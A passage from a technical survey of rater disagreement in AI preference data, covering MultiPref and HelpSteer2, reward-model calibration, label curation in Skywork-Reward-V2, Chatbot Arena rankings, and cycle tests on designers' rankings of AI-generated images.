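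Suppose three responses form a majority cycle in which each beats the next by 2 to 1. If two of them have the same features, the model must give them the same score, even though raters prefer one by 2 to 1. Giving all three different features removes that error, but the model then has to fit the whole cycle, which no scores can do. On datasets about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest excess loss at an intermediate number of features. They also show that training the features and scores together isn't guaranteed to find the best balance between the two errors.

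Overruling a unanimous preference may also be justified sometimes. Ge and colleagues assume that raters never err, but if five raters independently judge a pair, each with a 0.6 probability of being right, all five are wrong 1 percent of the time and all five are right 8 percent of the time. About 12 percent of unanimous judgments would then be wrong, and a model that learns from similar comparisons might be right to reverse them. This could justify some of the reversals in the Habermas Machine data, where only five people judged each pair, but not a reversal when hundreds of independent raters agree.

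A developer can check for such reversals by finding the pairs on which all raters agree and seeing whether the reward model ranks them the same way. This check requires several labels per pair, because a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

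## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: the causes of disagreement and what reward models learn from it

MultiPref, released by the Allen Institute for AI, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 are two of the few preference datasets with separate labels from several raters for each pair. Both were first released with merged labels, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the individual labels in *Diverging Preferences* and used them to study why raters disagree. They conclude that most disagreements come from underspecified tasks and differing tastes in style, which challenges the assumption that dissenting labels are just noise.

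### How often the raters disagree

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Four raters compared each pair and marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. Two of the four were crowdworkers and two were screened experts, as *Whose Gold?* notes. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Its raters scored the helpfulness of each response separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues count a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

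A pair of responses is called a diverging preference if raters disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverge, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, compared with 0.89 for the filtered labels of HelpSteer3.

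These shares are weak evidence of why the raters disagreed. If four raters share a ranking and each independently picks the better response 88 percent of the time, they will split on 40 percent of pairs (1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴). Three raters who each do so 91 percent of the time will split on 25 percent. The calculation leaves out ties and the strength of preferences, but it shows that fairly careful raters who share a ranking could disagree about as often as these raters did.

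The strength of the preferences is more informative. In 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, one rater found the first response significantly better and another found the second significantly better. The same was true of 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters should make ordinary misjudgments mostly when responses are similar in quality, and they would then report a slight preference. If two raters have strong, opposite preferences, they have probably applied different standards, or one has missed something serious.

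### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
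| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Hallucinations and other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses had 356 and 53 words. It is hard to say which response truly ranks higher, or which raters got it wrong.

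Raters can also disagree because a prompt is underspecified. In one example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response described itself as a database server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Two raters could agree on which response suits each reading of the request and still prefer different responses because they read it differently. Another sentence in the prompt might have resolved the disagreement. But the reward model receives the same ambiguous prompt and has to give each response a single score, so the raters' labels are still not noisy views of one ranking.

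The causes of disagreement also depend on a dataset's prompts. Safety concerns and differences between two refusals are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but don't appear in the HelpSteer2 sample.

The last category covers errors in the responses, so 14 and 24 percent are not the shares of disagreements caused by rater mistakes. The true share could be lower, because a rater who notices a false claim and considers it minor has not made a mistake, unlike one who overlooks it. It could also be higher, because a careless click leaves no trace in the text of a response, and a coder who reads only the texts would attribute the resulting split to something else.

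The samples are small. Even if the 14 percent for errors comes from 100 pairs, the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent. To test the categories, three of the paper's authors each coded another 50 pairs per dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which they used to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This moderate agreement is good enough to trust the broad pattern of causes but not their exact order.

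A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The coders looked only at pairs that raters disagreed on, and had to infer the raters' reasons. Nearly any two responses differ in length or format, so someone looking for a cause will usually find one. If the coders had also coded unanimous pairs, without knowing which were which, they could have checked whether differences in length are more common among the divided pairs. The taxonomy makes it plausible that most of these disagreements are matters of taste or interpretation, but it doesn't establish how many are.

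### What a majority vote removes

MultiPref's official labels come from a majority vote, which makes a 3 to 1 split look unanimous. The vote also exaggerates preferences across the whole dataset. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the longer response, and four randomly chosen raters judge each pair. If the developer discards 2 to 2 splits, the longer response wins 73 percent of the remaining pairs. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these labels perfectly gives longer responses a log-odds advantage of 0.97, when 0.41 would match the raters. Adding more raters to each pair increases the exaggeration, because the majority labels become more one-sided while the raters' preference stays at 60 percent.

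Picking a single winner can also hide how much support the other options have. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the third of three responses won on only 14 of the 107 prompts, but at least two of the three judges accepted it on 73.

### How decisive the reward models are

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on reward models by training separate models for each dataset from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They trained some on majority labels and others on all the labels, with each rater's answer as a separate training example. The paper describes 500 held-out pairs per dataset, but its results table lists 576 for HelpSteer2.

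For the Bradley-Terry models, the table below gives the average probability that the model assigned to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 50 percent. HelpSteer2's separate scores also made it possible to train regression models, which predict a response's score from 1 to 5. For the regression models, the table gives the average gap between the predicted scores of the two responses.

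| Pairs | MultiPref: number | Majority labels | All labels | HelpSteer2: number | Majority labels | All labels | Regression, majority labels | Regression, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% | 298 | 75.1% | 71.8% | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| Agreed tie | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% | 117 | 67.3% | 63.1% | 0.412 | 0.340 |
| Diverging | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% | 147 | 72.2% | 67.8% | 0.706 | 0.573 |
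| Diverging, strong preferences on both sides | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% | 69 | 73.1% | 69.4% | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| All pairs | 500 | 76.2% | 64.7% | 576 | 72.5% | 68.8% | 0.683 | 0.565 |

A pair is an agreed preference if no rater chose the response that the majority rejected, and an agreed tie if most raters called it a tie. The strongly divided pairs are a subset of the diverging ones.

On MultiPref, the models were about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, and slightly more decisive when raters had strong preferences on both sides. The HelpSteer2 models were somewhat less decisive on diverging pairs overall, but the regression models again had their largest gaps on the strongly divided ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models learn to favor one side when raters disagree, and so reward a language model for serving one group of users.

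This conclusion is convincing for models trained on majority labels. If four raters disagree, the most lopsided split they can have is 3 to 1, or 75 percent, yet the MultiPref model's average confidence on diverging pairs was 79.8 percent. Training on all the labels reduced this to 66.3 percent, which is roughly in line with splits of 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 2 to 2. But the model trained this way also averaged only 66.9 percent on agreed preferences, which is too low because no rater dissented on those pairs.

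The paper also reports how often each model's choice matched an individual rater's label. On MultiPref, the model trained on all labels matched 64.8 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 64.7 percent. The model trained on majority labels matched 66.3 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 76.2 percent. The difference is similar but smaller on HelpSteer2, with 67.8 percent accuracy and 68.8 percent confidence for all labels, and 68.3 and 72.5 percent for majority labels. The comparison is rough because the confidence figures average over pairs and the accuracy figures over labels. But most of the overconfidence seems to come from merging the labels, since it nearly disappears when the same kind of model is trained on all of them.

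### Detecting divided pairs

Bradley-Terry models trained on all the labels did not learn which pairs would divide people. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' rewards as a sign of division.

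They then tried reward models that predict a range of values for each response. The mean-variance model gives each response an average reward and a spread, so the difference between two responses' rewards also has a distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted probability of that label, and training fits these probabilities to the raters' labels. The model flags a pair as divided when the spreads are large compared with the gap between the averages. For HelpSteer2, a second model predicts how likely raters are to give a response each score from 1 to 5, and it flags a response as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

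| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Earlier mean-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
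| New mean-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model for each dataset improves AUROC by about 0.16 over the single-score models, but at an AUROC of 0.615 the model still ranks a divided pair below an undivided one almost 40 percent of the time. Part of the gain may come from better use of the labels. The new method learns from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences, whereas the Bradley-Terry models and the earlier mean-variance method use only which response a rater preferred.

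The extra information also helps with a problem that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The probability of preferring one response depends on the gap between the averages divided by the combined spread. Doubling every average and every spread leaves these probabilities unchanged, so labels that record only which response was preferred can't determine how large the spreads are. Zhang and colleagues' fixed boundaries between ties, slight preferences and significant preferences set a scale, because doubling the averages and spreads would make ties less likely.

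Fang and colleagues solve the problem by also asking whether each response passes a low quality threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84 percent chance of passing the first and a 50 percent chance of passing the second. If its score follows a normal distribution, the average and spread must both be about 1. Fang and colleagues report better results than the alternatives on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, they generated the threshold labels from other reward models and language-model judges, so the estimated spreads partly reflect how those models score responses.

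### Whether this refutes a shared ranking

A Bradley-Terry model can represent a divided pair by giving the two responses nearly equal scores, so the decisive scores don't show that the raters lack a shared ranking. Fang and colleagues criticize the model because it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the difference in reward. This loses information, because a pair that everyone finds equally good and a pair that splits raters into two halves with strong opposing preferences both get a probability of 50 percent. But it doesn't force the model to be confident about either pair, so high confidence on a divided pair shows that the model is poorly calibrated or that its training labels no longer record the split.

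The reward models were about equally confident on agreed and divided MultiPref pairs. Two versions of the one-ranking assumption make different predictions about this. In Condorcet's model, raters have the same chance of error on every pair, so whether four of them split is a matter of luck. A reward model should then be equally confident on both kinds of pair, and nothing in the text should help to detect the divided ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, splits should be most common between responses of similar quality, so a good reward model should be less confident on divided pairs.

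The single-score models' AUROC values are slightly below 0.5, which is closer to Condorcet's prediction. The distributional models' results contradict it, because these models can partly predict from the text which pairs will divide people. Some of this success may come from recognizing nearly identical responses, which the definition of divergence mostly excludes because they seldom provoke a strong preference. But if the success reflects more than that, the disagreements depend on the content of the responses and aren't just careless clicks spread evenly over the dataset.

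The Bradley-Terry prediction also looks wrong, though the evidence is weak. The models agreed with individual labels only about two thirds of the time, so their scores may be too crude to show that raters split mainly on close pairs. A large predicted spread may mean that raters value a response differently, or that they share a standard but find the response hard to judge, for example because it contains a subtle mathematical error.

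The coded causes are more relevant to the question, despite their weaknesses. If raters disagreed about length, format or the meaning of the prompt in most of the pairs that divided them, better raters would still disagree. Raters on both sides often had strong preferences, which fits this explanation well. Together these findings make a single shared ranking unlikely for open-ended requests, although neither dataset shows how many dissenting labels were mistakes.

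### Disagreement as something to remove

Many developers still treat conflicting labels as noise. *RE-PO* (2025), for example, estimates how reliable each of 227 MultiPref raters is and gives less weight to those with low estimates. It finds that most raters are reliable but a substantial minority are less so, and language models trained this way did better on an automatic benchmark. But a careful rater who consistently prefers short answers when most others prefer long ones would also seem unreliable, so the estimates can't distinguish careless raters from those with unusual tastes.

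Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which introduces a family of open reward models. They collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, later joined by some of the paper's authors, first labeled a small part under a strict protocol, using search engines and language models to help check facts and code. Language models then labeled more pairs, using the annotators' decisions on similar pairs as examples. Finally, two reward models filtered the remaining millions of pairs. One, called the gold reward model, learned only from pairs the annotators had verified.

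Liu and colleagues tested the procedure by relabeling the annotators' pairs in several ways and counting how often the new labels matched the original human labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Humans without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

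The last method seems to agree with the project's own annotators, whose labels serve as the answer key, more than humans agree with each other. It is also given the annotators' decisions on similar pairs, which the people working without language-model tools apparently didn't have. So the annotators applied a standard consistent enough for a language model to learn, which wouldn't be possible if their labels were mostly random. The figures don't measure how many other people share that standard.

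It is reasonable to say that curation finds the right answer for objective pairs. If raters disagree about whether a program works, someone can run it, and the raters who were wrong should accept the result. About three quarters of the pairs that Liu and colleagues classified were objective, and information seeking and coding made up over 70 percent of the dataset. A method that suits this material may not suit requests for advice or poetry.

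Before anyone measured agreement, annotators had also given priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded a pair if they couldn't decide which response was better. The 84 percent therefore covers only subjective pairs on which at least one annotator had been able to choose, and the pairs most likely to divide people may be missing.

Filtering by reward model also creates consistency. Suppose the labels on three responses form a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a, and the gold reward model scores a highest and c lowest. The filter can keep the first two labels, but it drops or reverses the third. The remaining labels fit a single order because the model used to select them gives each response one score. Liu and colleagues describe this as resolving conflicts, but they also say that cycles can arise when a question has several defensible answers or when groups of annotators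 differ. In those cases, the filter keeps some legitimate preferences and drops or reverses others.

Some outside evidence suggests that the curated labels capture more than the annotators' own tastes. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 77.3 percent, while the best earlier open reward models in the comparison scored 64.2 percent. People also agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the final filter kept and 92 percent of those it reversed. The pairs in this last stage had no human labels before filtering, so the filter was mostly correcting other models rather than overruling human dissenters. These results suggest that curation can recover what most people prefer, but not that the minority is wrong.

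The language models used for labeling may also consistently favor one side of questions that divide human raters. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model with a standard prompt for comparing two responses. The model picked a winner in 73.8 percent of diverging MultiPref pairs, about as often as for agreed preferences (73.1 percent). When raters disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with the request and the other refused, the model chose the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. If a developer uses such judgments as labels, the labels can favor complying fairly uniformly even though the raters were divided. Examples from human annotators may reduce this tendency, but the labels then depend on what a small team prefers.

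Developers can have a practical reason to want consistent labels even if they don't believe in one true ranking. Liu and colleagues mention early experiments in which reward models trained on opposing preferences picked up superficial cues such as text format. They describe these findings as under-studied and question whether one reward model can capture the full range of human preferences. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by contrast, three annotators judged each pair, and reward models trained on all the labels, including the conflicting ones, still performed well on pairs where all three agreed. So a model can learn the preferences people share even when the dissenting labels are kept.

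To tell whether curators found a consensus or imposed one, researchers could go back to the raters who disagreed and show them what the curators knew, such as a failed test or a source that contradicts a claim. If the minority then changes its mind, the original split was at least partly error. If raters who understand the prompt the same way and have the same facts still split 60 to 40, the curated label records a decision to follow one side.

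## Expert and crowd raters: opposite labels, the same ranking of six models

Each MultiPref pair has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts, so the dataset can be used to test whether the choice of raters changes the result. Anik Jha, an independent researcher, made this comparison in *Whose Gold?*, an August 2026 preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. Experts and crowdworkers often labeled the same pair differently, but they ranked the six models that wrote the responses in the same order. Raters who disagree about which of two responses is better may therefore still agree on how the models rank.

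### Opposite winners on one pair in eleven

Each label is a win for one of the two responses or a tie. The two experts on a pair gave different labels half the time, which left no majority, so Jha's main analysis keeps only the pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Jha repeated the analysis on human judgments from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, where the pools were the benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts.

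| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which both pools were unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Pools gave different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Pools named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models whose rank differed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

These reversals could occur even if experts and crowdworkers applied the same standards. Suppose there are no ties, all four raters share a ranking, and each independently picks the better response 80 percent of the time. Both pools would then be unanimous on 46 percent of pairs, and they would pick opposite winners on 11 percent of those.

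Regrouping the raters would be more informative. When two experts and two crowdworkers split evenly, either the experts oppose the crowdworkers or each side has one of each, which can happen in two ways. If the pools made no difference, the experts would oppose the crowdworkers in a third of the even splits. The preprint doesn't report the actual share.

### How averaging hides the reversals

A model's win rate is its average result over all its comparisons, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two models meet on 1,000 prompts, and experts and crowdworkers pick opposite winners on 92 of them. If the crowdworkers prefer the first model on 50 of those prompts and the second on 42, the first model's win rate is only 0.8 percentage points higher with crowdworkers than with experts.

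In MultiPref, switching rater pools changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, and these changes had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The average model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so random errors alone would probably produce changes of about 1 point. The pools therefore seem to differ slightly in which models they favor, but not enough to change the order.

Whether the ranking stays the same when the pool changes depends on how far apart the models are. From top to bottom, the gaps between neighboring models are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha calculates that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38 percent chance of swapping places when the pool changed. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank in 28 percent of the samples. The estimated chance of such a change rises to 86 percent with ten models spread evenly over the same range of win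 rates, and to almost 100 percent with twenty.

Even the 28 percent may be too low. Jha supports it with a separate calculation that gives nearly the same figure, but it spaces the six models evenly, about 4 points apart. The same method gives about 60 percent when applied to the actual gaps. The identical rankings are therefore weak evidence that rankings in general don't depend on who the raters are, especially since public leaderboards often compare dozens of models.

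The result also depends on how a pool's label is chosen when its two raters disagree. Jha tried several rules on all 10,461 pairs. Three of them order the possible labels by priority and use the higher-priority label of the two.

| Treatment of a split pool | Different labels | Opposite winners | Models whose rank differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 |
| Count it as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 |
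| First response, second response, tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 |
| Second response, tie, first response | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 |
| First response, tie, second response | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 |

The 9.2 and 2.5 percent figures count the same 265 or so pairs, because if a split pool counts as a tie, two pools can pick opposite winners only if both are unanimous. The 2.5 percent is those pairs' share of the whole dataset. The 29.8 percent comes from the rule Jha used for the leaderboard, and many of those reversals exist only because the rule counted a split as a win.

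Only the last rule makes the pools rank the models differently. Jha considers this an artifact, because raters chose the second response 1.78 times as often as the first and the mirror-image rule leaves the rankings identical. That seems plausible, but the pools still agree under most, not all, ways of merging two labels.

### Raters who share a ranking but differ in accuracy

Raters may all perceive the same true scores, but some may perceive them more accurately than others. This is a middle position between assuming that raters share one ranking and are equally error-prone, and assuming that they are accurate but have different rankings. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models this idea by extending the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 account of judgment, in which a rater perceives each option's true score plus random noise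 and prefers the option with the higher perceived score.

The heterogeneous Thurstone model gives each rater u a precision γᵤ and divides that rater's noise by it. The probability that u prefers i to j is F(γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the true scores and F is a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1. If F is the logistic function, this is the Bradley-Terry model with every score difference multiplied by the rater's precision. If two scores differ by 1, a rater with precision 2 then picks the better option 88 percent of the time, and a rater with precision 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time. Fitting the model estimates the scores and precisions together, so consistent raters have more influence.

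Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, apply the model to tasks such as judging the difficulty of delivery routes. They attribute couriers' disagreements to differences in expertise, which is reasonable for a question about effort. They prove that if the model is true and raters differ in precision, it estimates the scores more efficiently than a model that treats all raters alike. But the proof assumes shared scores, so it can't justify assuming them for preferences between chatbot answers. Jin and colleagues allow a negative precision for "adversarial" raters who report the true order in reverse, but an honest rater with opposite tastes would also get a negative estimate.

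The model makes the testable prediction that experts and crowdworkers disagree less often as the gap in true score between two options grows. Suppose the gap is d, an expert picks the better option with probability p = F(γₑd), and a crowdworker does so with probability q = F(γ꜀d). They disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When d is 0, p and q are both one half, and so is the chance of disagreement. As d grows, p and q approach 1 and the chance of disagreement falls toward 0. With the logistic function and precisions γₑ = 2 and γ꜀ = 1, the chance of disagreement is 32 percent at a gap of 1 and 13 percent at a gap of 2.

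In Jha's data, disagreement between the pools did not decline as the gap between models widened. The pools gave different labels on 48.1 percent of pairs in the third with the most closely matched models, 50.3 percent in the middle third, and 51.4 percent in the third with the widest gaps.

This is a less serious problem for the model because Jha measured the gaps between language models rather than between individual responses. The better language model often writes the worse of two responses. Suppose the difference in quality between two language models' responses follows a bell curve across prompts, and the better one writes the better response 70 percent of the time. The average size of the difference, whichever response is better, is then only 13 percent larger than for two equally good language models, so disagreement should still fall, but only slightly.

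The figures also count it as a disagreement when one pool calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so disagreement can rise even when both pools see the same ranking more clearly. For example, if two models are closely matched and each pool independently calls 60 percent of pairs ties and splits the rest equally between the models, the pools' labels differ on 56 percent of pairs. If the models are farther apart and each pool independently calls 40 percent of pairs ties, favors the better model on 50 percent, and favors the worse one on 10 percent, the labels differ on 58 percent.

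The preprint also doesn't specify which tie-breaking rule produced the three figures. Their average, 49.9 percent, matches only the rule under which the pools ranked four models differently. A better test would use separate raters to measure the gap between each pair of responses, then check how often the pools pick opposite winners when neither calls a tie. The flat pattern is only slight evidence against a shared ranking with unequal accuracy.

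### Chatbot Arena's order of models

Chatbot Arena's users enter any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or call a tie (Chiang, Zheng et al., *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Before fitting Bradley-Terry scores, the site's operators weight the votes so that each pair of models counts equally, however often users saw it. The resulting ranking should therefore be close to the models' Borda order.

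Chiang and colleagues found, as Jha did, that raters can disagree on individual labels and still rank models in the same order. They asked graduate students to fact-check and relabel 160 comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with each of two weaker models. The students agreed with the original users on 73 to 83 percent of comparisons, but both groups favored GPT-4-Turbo, which won 76 and 81 percent of the users' votes against the two models and between 82 and 89 percent of the students'. The models were so far apart that a change in their order would have been surprising.

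The order also seems to change little when errors in the scores are corrected. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that when two models are closely related, the stronger one wins more often than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied it would win 60.3 percent. Correcting for this pattern barely changed the leaderboard. Differences between voters could be one cause, but the Arena data can't separate this from other explanations.

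The ranking is less reliable for models with close scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which models lead.

### Different users and different tasks

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that Arena's overall ranking hides several conflicting ones. They divided about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models from 2025 by language and task. Rankings fitted to one language predicted votes in that language much better than the overall ranking did, but rankings fitted to one task offered little improvement. Grok-4, third overall, came last among users writing in Afro-Asiatic languages.

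These results probably exaggerate the differences. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so the average model in them appeared in fewer than two votes, and Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A ranking can match so few votes without describing a stable preference. They also report that 72 percent of decisive votes are canceled by an opposite vote on the same two models. A 64 to 36 split on every pair of models would be enough to produce that figure.

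Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change after each result. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most users. But the average user had entered only 59 different prompts to compare 20 models, so each model appeared in roughly six of that user's comparisons. The two methods also gave very different correlations from the same votes, which suggests that many individual rankings were mostly noise. Comparing rankings from two halves of each user's votes would show how much of their difference from the overall ranking is stable.

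Larger groups of raters provide better evidence. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 people in the United States and Britain who compared 28 models in conversations on topics of their choice. Each demographic group supplied at least 1,848 comparisons. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In Britain, Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among people aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 or over. Many lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

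The top place was more stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and on all four narrower criteria, such as reasoning and communication style. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided Arena votes by language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the strongest model on average in those votes, although it did noticeably worse in some languages than in others.

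The type of task affects the performance gap between models and sometimes their order. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97 percent of comparisons on programming games in Python but 53 percent on recommending films. It led on every topic they reported, but the mix of prompts could decide which model ranks higher when two are more evenly matched. In Petrova and colleagues' study, Grok 3 ranked second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style.

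### Why models are easier to rank than responses

Suppose that on every prompt, 55 percent of potential raters prefer model X's response to model Y's. The majority of five raters on a single prompt picks X's response only 59 percent of the time. But with one label on each of 1,000 prompts, X wins most of the labels more than 99.9 percent of the time. The order of the two models is then almost certain, even though five labels are weak evidence about any one pair of responses.

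This works whether the other 45 percent make mistakes or sincerely prefer Y. So we can recover a ranking of models even if raters don't share a ranking of responses, but it describes average support among particular users on particular prompts. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a single measure of quality may not explain what a whole society prefers, and proposes leaderboards that represent different preferences fairly.

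A reward model benefits less from averaging because it has to score individual responses. The same problem affects language models used as judges, which developers often validate by comparing their choices with human labels one pair at a time. Jha tested three judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge's measured accuracy can therefore depend on which pool supplied the labels, even when both pools rank the models identically.

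## Five designers ranking four images: a test for cycles

A ranking of language models averages over so many prompts that it can look the same whether or not raters agree about any one response. A more direct test is to have several people rank the same few options and check how often their majority preferences form a cycle. If raters share one ranking but make random errors, cycles are rarer than if everyone ranked the options at random. Some mixtures of opposed groups make cycles more common than random ranking would. The cycle rate is therefore evidence about why raters disagree, although a low rate fits several explanations.

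### How often cycles occur by chance

Three raters who each choose one of the six orders of a, b and c at random can produce 216 profiles. For a to beat b, b to beat c and c to beat a, each of these three preferences needs at least two votes, or six in total. No ranking supplies more than two of those votes, and only abc, bca and cab supply two. So each rater must hold a different one of these three rankings, because if two raters shared one, some preference would get fewer than two votes. The three rankings can be assigned to the raters in 6 ways, which gives 6 profiles. The reverse cycle gives another 6, so random rankings produce a cycle in 12 of 216 profiles, or 5.6 percent.

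The table compares this baseline with other kinds of rater. The errors follow the Mallows model, where p is the chance of ordering two neighbors correctly.

| Raters' rankings of three options | Cycle rate with three raters | Cycle rate with five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| One shared ranking, p = 0.7 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| One shared ranking, p = 0.55 | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| A third of the population each for abc, bca and cab, no errors | 22% | 37% |
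| Half each for abc and cba, no errors | 0% | 0% |
| Half each for abc and cba, p = 0.7 | 5.0% | 6.5% |

A rate well above the baseline is strong evidence of opposed groups, because neither random choice nor a shared ranking would produce it. A low rate doesn't rule them out. Two groups whose members never err can't produce a cycle if the number of raters is odd, since the larger group wins every comparison. Even with frequent errors, two groups with exactly opposite rankings produce slightly fewer cycles than random choice.

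If raters share a ranking but are barely better than chance at reproducing it, they produce cycles almost as often as people who rank at random, and it would take a large number of profiles to detect the difference.

### Nine criteria for graphic design

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) applied this test to professional designers' judgments of AI-generated images. Four models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) each made an image for every prompt, and the prompts described flyers, logos, presentations and similar work. Designers saw two images at a time, without knowing which models had made them, and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then turned each designer's choices on a prompt into a ranking of the four images.

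Ten designers took part, in two groups of five. One group judged style, and the other judged how well an image followed a literal description. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts, so the dataset has 720 profiles and 3,600 individual rankings.

Zhu and colleagues measured Kendall's tau, the average majority and the cycle rate. For two designers, Kendall's tau is the share of image pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, and the study averaged this over all pairs of designers. It is 0 on average for random rankings and 1 for complete agreement. The average majority is the mean share of the five designers on the winning side of a pair. The cycle rate is the share of prompts on which the majorities among the four images contain a cycle. Simulated random rankings gave a cycle rate of 21.1 percent, much higher than with three options because four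 images contain four sets of three, each of which could form a cycle.

The researchers also took samples of the same size (five people and four options) from existing data on sushi, films and photo-style images. The p-values come from a two-sided binomial test of each cycle rate against the random rate.

| Criterion or dataset | Average tau | Average majority | Prompts with a cycle | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
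| Style: overall preference | 0.159 | 74.4% | 12 of 80 (15.0%) | above 0.05 |
| Style: mood and tone | 0.147 | 73.7% | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | above 0.05 |
| Style: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 73.4% | 7 of 80 (8.7%) | 0.006 |
| Style: color harmony | 0.103 | 72.3% | 11 of 80 (13.8%) | above 0.05 |
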